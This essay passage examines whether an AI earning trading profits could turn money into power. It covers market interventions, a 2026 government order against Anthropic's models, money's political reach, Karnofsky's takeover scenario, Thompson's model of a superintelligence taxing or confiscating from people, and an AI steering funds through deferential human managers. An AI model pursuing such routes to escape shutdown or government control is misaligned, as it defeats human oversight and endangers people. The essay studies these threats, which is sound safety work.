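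Regulators are still deciding how to supervise AI agents that handle money. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists agents as a new area of risk and warns that they could exceed what a customer intended, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. In July the two federal market regulators were still developing their rules for AI, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Roberts adds that nobody knows who would be liable if agents caused serious damage. An agent has no assets of its own, so people or companies would have to pay. Robinhood says that hosting an agent doesn't count as giving financial advice and compares the agent's suggestions to a friend's.

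### Whether the world would close its markets

A trader with clear legal title could still lose the use of the money if enough people objected. In *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter predicted that the world would permanently shut its stock markets before tolerating a dominant trader. The commenter expected that anyone who wanted to buy shares would then have to do so in person and sign on paper.

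Exchanges have closed before, but for other reasons. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for about four months when the First World War began. Today's automatic halts are much shorter. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halt happened four times in March 2020. These halts respond to falling prices, so a trader who grew rich while prices rose would not trigger them.

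Exchanges can respond more precisely to a single trader. In 1979 the Hunt brothers, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, and their partners bought so much silver that they helped drive its price from about $6 an ounce to nearly $50 by January 1980. The exchanges limited how much silver any trader could hold through futures contracts, and New York's main metals exchange then allowed only trades that reduced existing positions. By the end of March the price was below $11, and the Hunts could not meet their debts.

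An exchange can also cancel completed trades. In March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled within hours on the London Metal Exchange, where a Chinese producer had bet heavily on a fall. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled about $12 billion of that day's trades. Two firms, Elliott and Jane Street, sued over their lost profits, but the High Court in London ruled for the exchange.

Jane Street's case in India is closer to that of a trader who wins too much. In July 2025 the Indian securities regulator accused the firm of manipulating share indexes, barred it from the market and ordered it to hand over about $570 million. The regulator calculated that Jane Street had made more than $4 billion in India in a little over two years. The firm denied the accusation but deposited the money, and the regulator lifted the ban within three weeks.

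These cases suggest that authorities would act long before one trader owned most of the market, and that they could suspend that trader's firm instead of closing the market, which would cost other investors much less. But the silver and nickel prices had moved wildly, and the Indian regulator could point to trades it considered illegal. A trader who bought slowly in many countries and broke no rules would give officials less reason to act. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it. A very large buyer therefore couldn't stay hidden, but the disclosure rule wouldn't stop it from buying more.

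The commenter's scenario is also remote. By the rough estimate given earlier, a trader who always knew which way 500 shares would move the next day could make at most $190 billion a year. That is less than half of 1 percent of the value of the American stock market at the end of 2020. The index fund managers Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together hold about a fifth of the typical large American company. Even at 2020 prices, the perfect trader would need more than 40 years to match their holdings. Nobody has closed the markets because of the index funds, though the shares belong to millions of clients rather than to the managers. A trader who makes $10 billion a year and spends it on AI is much more plausible, and people who watch only the stock market might not be alarmed.

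### The order of June 2026

Governments can also act against the AI rather than the money. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had raised $65 billion the month before, but the models were still unavailable until 1 July.

The government had little explicit authority over the release of models. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for companies to give officials early access to their best models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

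The order is good evidence that a government can quickly override a rich AI company, at least one whose offices and staff are in that government's country. But the order was brief and did not take away Anthropic's money, and the company sold about $81 billion of shares in November. A trading fund that used its models only for its own research would be a harder target, because it would have no product to withdraw and officials might not know what its models could do. Officials could still cut off its supplies, and so could private companies, as Nvidia's reported limits on renting chips to Chinese firms suggest.

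### What money can be exchanged for

Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether strength in one field brings influence in others, usually using military force as the example. David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that a resource can be powerful for one purpose and useless for another. Planes loaded with nuclear bombs, for example, are no help in a crisis that calls for conventional bombs. He wanted anyone who called a state powerful to specify whom it could influence and on what issues.

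Robert Art replied in *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996) that force is more fungible than Baldwin claimed. A state that protects its allies influences how they trade and invest, and it can link one issue to another. In 1967, for example, while the United States was considering withdrawing troops from West Germany, the West German central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for American gold.

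Baldwin and Art both accept that money is more fungible than force. Baldwin argued that politics has no equivalent of money, because no common unit puts a price on votes, treaties and threats. A trader's billions buy a great deal where there are sellers but may achieve little elsewhere. A trader could also benefit from what Art called linkage, using strength in one area to gain influence in another. If a firm handled much of the trading in a country's government bonds, officials might hesitate to punish it because its departure would raise the government's borrowing costs.

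Elections are a useful test of what money buys in politics because spending is large and results are public. Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors prefer to back likely winners. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt compared repeat US House races between the same two candidates, which largely removed the effect of their personal qualities. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate at most about a third of a percentage point of the vote.

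Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact, such as visits and leaflets, had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa.

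Money seems to have more influence on questions that few voters follow. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that companies lobbying for a temporary American tax break had gained $220 for every dollar they spent. Their figure overstates the usual return, because it comes from a campaign that succeeded. But lobbying can change a single rule on trading or chips, which would matter more to a fund that wanted to keep its money than who won an election.

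### Intelligence, numbers and power

A very intelligent holder might find uses for money that Bloomberg missed. Bostrom supports this idea by pointing out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom also expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead compare as an elephant does to a mouse, since the elephant has a much larger brain but doesn't rule the world.

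Others in the discussion attribute human power mostly to culture. One wrote that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power, because they lacked writing and most other technology. Another replied that early humans had already spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did, so intelligence must have contributed. If accumulated knowledge explains most of human power, Davis's objection would apply fully to a system trained only on prices but less to a language model, which learns much of that knowledge in training.

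Holden Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes avoids Davis's objection because it doesn't require AIs to be smarter than people. He imagines several hundred million copies of a human-level AI, more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. People would have good reason to worry about such a population even if it included no geniuses.

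Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but he thinks a large enough population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself. He also considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system can dominate. He answers that this balance fails if AIs on all sides cooperate against people. He assumes such cooperation for the sake of argument, and his conclusion depends heavily on it. If the AIs that people use for defence stay loyal, the attackers lose most of their advantage in numbers.

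Trading profits alone would not pay for a population that large. Medallion's $7 billion a year would rent about 270,000 H100s at $3 an hour. If each chip ran one copy, the fund would have as many workers as a very large company, but Karnofsky's scenario has roughly a thousand times as many. The number of copies per chip could be much higher or lower. His scenario avoids the shortfall because the copies run on computers the developer has already paid for to train the original.

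### When a powerful AI would still pay

If an AI became stronger than everyone else, it might have no use for money, because it could take what it wanted. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines when it would trade with people instead. The AI in the model doesn't care about human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

At first, people are still strong enough to punish theft, and an AI that expects punishment buys zinc instead of stealing it. But people punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than the theft does, so they would tolerate thefts too small to be worth punishing. For the same reason, they would not close a fund if closing it would do more damage than its offences.

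Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move to a rival's territory, so it may prefer to take only part. Even if people have nowhere to go, it may still hold back, because people who lose everything stop producing. Let *S* be what it gains in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who now produce little, and *T* what it could take every year by leaving them enough to carry on. If it values a gain next year at δ times the same gain now, it prefers the steady tax when

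δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 20 and *T* is 50, the AI chooses the tax when δ is at least 50/80, or 0.625. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this threshold easily, because it has no natural lifespan and so has most of its existence ahead of it. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed, could make a powerful AI more likely to take everything at once.

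In the harshest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and it will if it is patient enough to wait for the zinc. Thompson concludes that the AI confiscates everything only when people can neither punish it nor leave, and it is short-sighted.

The calculation changes if the AI can invest what it takes. An AI that could double its resources every year would value a unit next year at half a unit now, however long it expected to live. Its δ would be 0.5, below the threshold of 0.625, so it would take everything. The fast compounding that makes trading profits worrying would also weaken Thompson's main reason for optimism.

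He also assumes that people's future output is worth preserving. If machines could replace it, *s* might rise to 45, because the AI would lose little when people stopped working. The threshold would then be about 0.91, and at an *s* of 50 or more the AI would always take everything. Thompson answers that even an AI better than people at every task would gain by leaving routine work to them and doing something more valuable itself. That may be true, but the gain could be smaller than the value of the land and energy people need to live. His last version also treats humanity as a single player, but real people would find it very hard to agree to produce less.

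Even where Thompson's argument holds, the outcome could be terrible. He accepts that the AI might enslave people, feeding and educating them only to raise their output. He claims only that the AI's self-interest would limit the damage.

In Thompson's model, the AI buys zinc at the market price mainly when other people can still punish theft. Money therefore matters most to an AI that is too weak to ignore the law, and governments can still freeze that AI's accounts or switch off its servers. The AI would have to use its trading profits to become strong enough for independence before governments acted.

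### Companies, states and an AI acting for itself

A company or fund easily passes the test of ownership, but the safety of its wealth depends on the government it operates under. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, and afterwards broke up his oil company, Yukos, over tax claims. Courts give American and European owners more protection, though Anthropic's experience shows that a government may be able to stop a company from using its best products without taking any property.

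A state's money is safest within its own borders, where the state makes the property rules. Other states can block access to money it holds abroad, as Western governments did when they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A state that had earned a fortune in New York or London could lose access to it just when it wanted to use the money against Western governments. It would do better to spend its profits on chips and keep them at home before any dispute began, if foreign suppliers were willing to sell them.

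An AI acting for itself needs a person to hold the account, unless Bayern is right about companies and a court agrees. That person can withdraw the money, change the password or hand everything to the police, and the AI cannot sue. Some of the AIs Karnofsky describes deal with this by recruiting human allies, but any of those allies might change sides.

However, an AI doesn't need to own money if the owner does whatever it advises. A fund's managers might approve every trade and purchase their AI proposes because its advice has been profitable for years. The account would be in their names and they would be liable for the losses, as Robinhood's customers are. The bans on AI personhood would not apply to them, and no regulator would see anything unusual in a fund buying more chips.
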